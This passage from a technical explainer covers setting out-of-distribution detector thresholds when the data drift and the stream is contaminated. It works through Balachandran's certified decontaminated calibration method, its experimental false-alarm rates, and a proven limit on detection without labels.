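If the builder knows how the data have changed, they can repair the threshold by weighting each calibration example in proportion to how much more common examples like it have become. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, stretching the in-distribution scores by 25% raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%, and applying the exact weights lowered it to 4.5%. In practice, the weights have to be estimated from recent data, which may contain the anomalies the detector is meant to find.

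### Correcting the quantile instead of the sample

Balachandran's method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), sets the threshold using the recent unlabelled stream. This accounts for drift, but the stream also contains OOD inputs. CDC estimates how common they are and adjusts the share of inputs that the threshold should flag, without trying to find and remove them.

1. It computes p-values for a window of recent inputs, using the old calibration set. Without drift, about half of the ID inputs should have a p-value above 0.5, while most OOD inputs should have a lower one. If n is the number of inputs in the window, the estimated OOD share is 1 − (number of p-values above 0.5)/(n/2).
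2. It adds a safety margin to this estimate. If the result is π̂, it sets the threshold so that it flags a share α(1 − π̂) of the window, minus another small margin for sampling error.
3. It applies this threshold to the next batch, then updates the window and repeats.

Suppose a window has 4,000 inputs, of which 1,900 have a p-value above 0.5. The estimated OOD share is 1 − 1,900/2,000 = 5%. Ignoring the margins, CDC with a 10% limit on false alarms flags 9.5% of the window. Even if every flagged input were ID, they would make up 9.5/95 = 10% of the ID inputs, so the limit holds wherever the OOD inputs lie.

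The same calculation shows why CDC is conservative. If the flagged 9.5% includes all the OOD inputs, flagged ID inputs make up only 4.5% of the window, and the false-alarm rate is 4.7% instead of the permitted 10%.

Drift usually makes the estimate too high, which is the safe direction because CDC then flags fewer inputs. If ID inputs have become more unusual, fewer of them have a p-value above 0.5, so CDC counts some of the drift as contamination. The estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs look ordinary and there is little drift. If it falls to zero, the worst case, the false-alarm rate can reach α/(1 − π), where π is the true OOD share. With α at 10%, that is 10.5% when π is 5% and 20% when π is 50%. A builder can avoid this risk by replacing the estimate with a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 10%, CDC flags at most 9% of the window, and the limit on false alarms holds as long as the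 true OOD share doesn't exceed 10%.

Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12% and no more than 10% of the inputs were OOD. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. CDC caught a median of about 67% of the OOD inputs that an oracle detector caught with a threshold set on held-out ID test data. This median ranged from 59% for text to 78% for public image encoders. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.3% and the median share caught was 63%.

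The proof assumes that inputs in the window arrive independently, but CDC's false-alarm rate was just as low (4.1%) when OOD inputs arrived in bursts. Balachandran also proves a version for bursts, but its margin is too large to be useful. With 4,000 inputs and bursts of up to 100, the margin is about 40 percentage points. Since the threshold should flag at most 10% of the window to begin with, the detector would flag nothing.

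### Two situations that look the same

CDC's caution is partly unavoidable. Balachandran proves that no method without labels can guarantee both a low false-alarm rate under drift and full detection under contamination, because drift and contamination can produce exactly the same stream.

Suppose the old threshold was set so that 10% of ID inputs exceed it, and a stream of 10,000 inputs now has 1,450 above it. There are two possible explanations:

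- **Contamination:** 9,500 inputs are ID, and 950 of them exceed the threshold as usual. The other 500 are OOD, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the 950.
- **Drift:** all 10,000 inputs are ID, but high scores have become more common.

The scores are the same in both cases, so a method without labels has to treat them the same way. If the inputs are all ID, it may flag no more than 1,000 of the 10,000. If 500 are OOD, they are spread evenly among the 1,450 high scores, so flagging the highest 1,000 catches only 1,000/1,450 = 69% of them. In general, the share of OOD inputs that such a method can be sure to catch is at most

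α / ( π + α(1 − π) ).

An oracle that knew the stream was contaminated would keep the old threshold. It would catch all 500 OOD inputs and still flag only 10% of the ID inputs.

The next table compares this ceiling with CDC's results for α = 10%. The last column shows the median share of the oracle's detections that CDC kept.

| OOD share of inputs | Ceiling in the worst case | CDC in the experiments |
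|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 81% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 54% |

CDC can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling applies only when OOD scores look exactly like high ID scores, and the OOD scores in the experiments didn't. So although CDC's overall 67% is close to the 69% ceiling, this doesn't show that CDC is close to the best possible method for these data. Some of CDC's losses come from the safety margins. Without the margin on the estimated OOD share, CDC kept 71% of the oracle's detections, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

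### What labels and assumptions change

A few labels can distinguish contamination from drift, provided a person can recognise the OOD inputs. In the example, about a third of the inputs above the old threshold are OOD if the stream is contaminated, and none are if it has only drifted. If a reviewer checks 20 of these inputs at random, the chance of missing the contamination is about 0.02%. A real stream may have both problems, and the reviewer would then need more labels to estimate the OOD share.

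A builder with a small clean set may not need labels to find out whether contamination is a concern. In simulations, the test in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) detected excessive contamination almost every time with only 20 clean calibration examples. But those examples have to match the current in-distribution data, or the test can flag drift as contamination.

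Assumptions about the data can also remove the ceiling, but the stream alone can't confirm them. If the builder can rule out drift, the old threshold is still correct. If OOD inputs are always more unusual than ID ones, the 1,000 highest scores in the example include all 500 OOD inputs, and a method without labels can catch every one. A limit on the OOD share helps less, but if that share can't exceed 1%, the ceiling is at least 91.7%.

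Label-Trim could address drift and contamination together if it used recent inputs as its calibration set. These inputs would reflect the drift, and the reviewer would remove OOD examples from among the highest scores. Bashari and colleagues' theorem would apply as long as the ID inputs in the set came from the same source as the next ID inputs. Neither they nor Balachandran tested this combination. In a stream with 5% OOD inputs, a set of 2,500 would contain about 125 of them, so 50 labels would leave at least 75. The detector would therefore still miss some OOD inputs that it would catch with a clean set.
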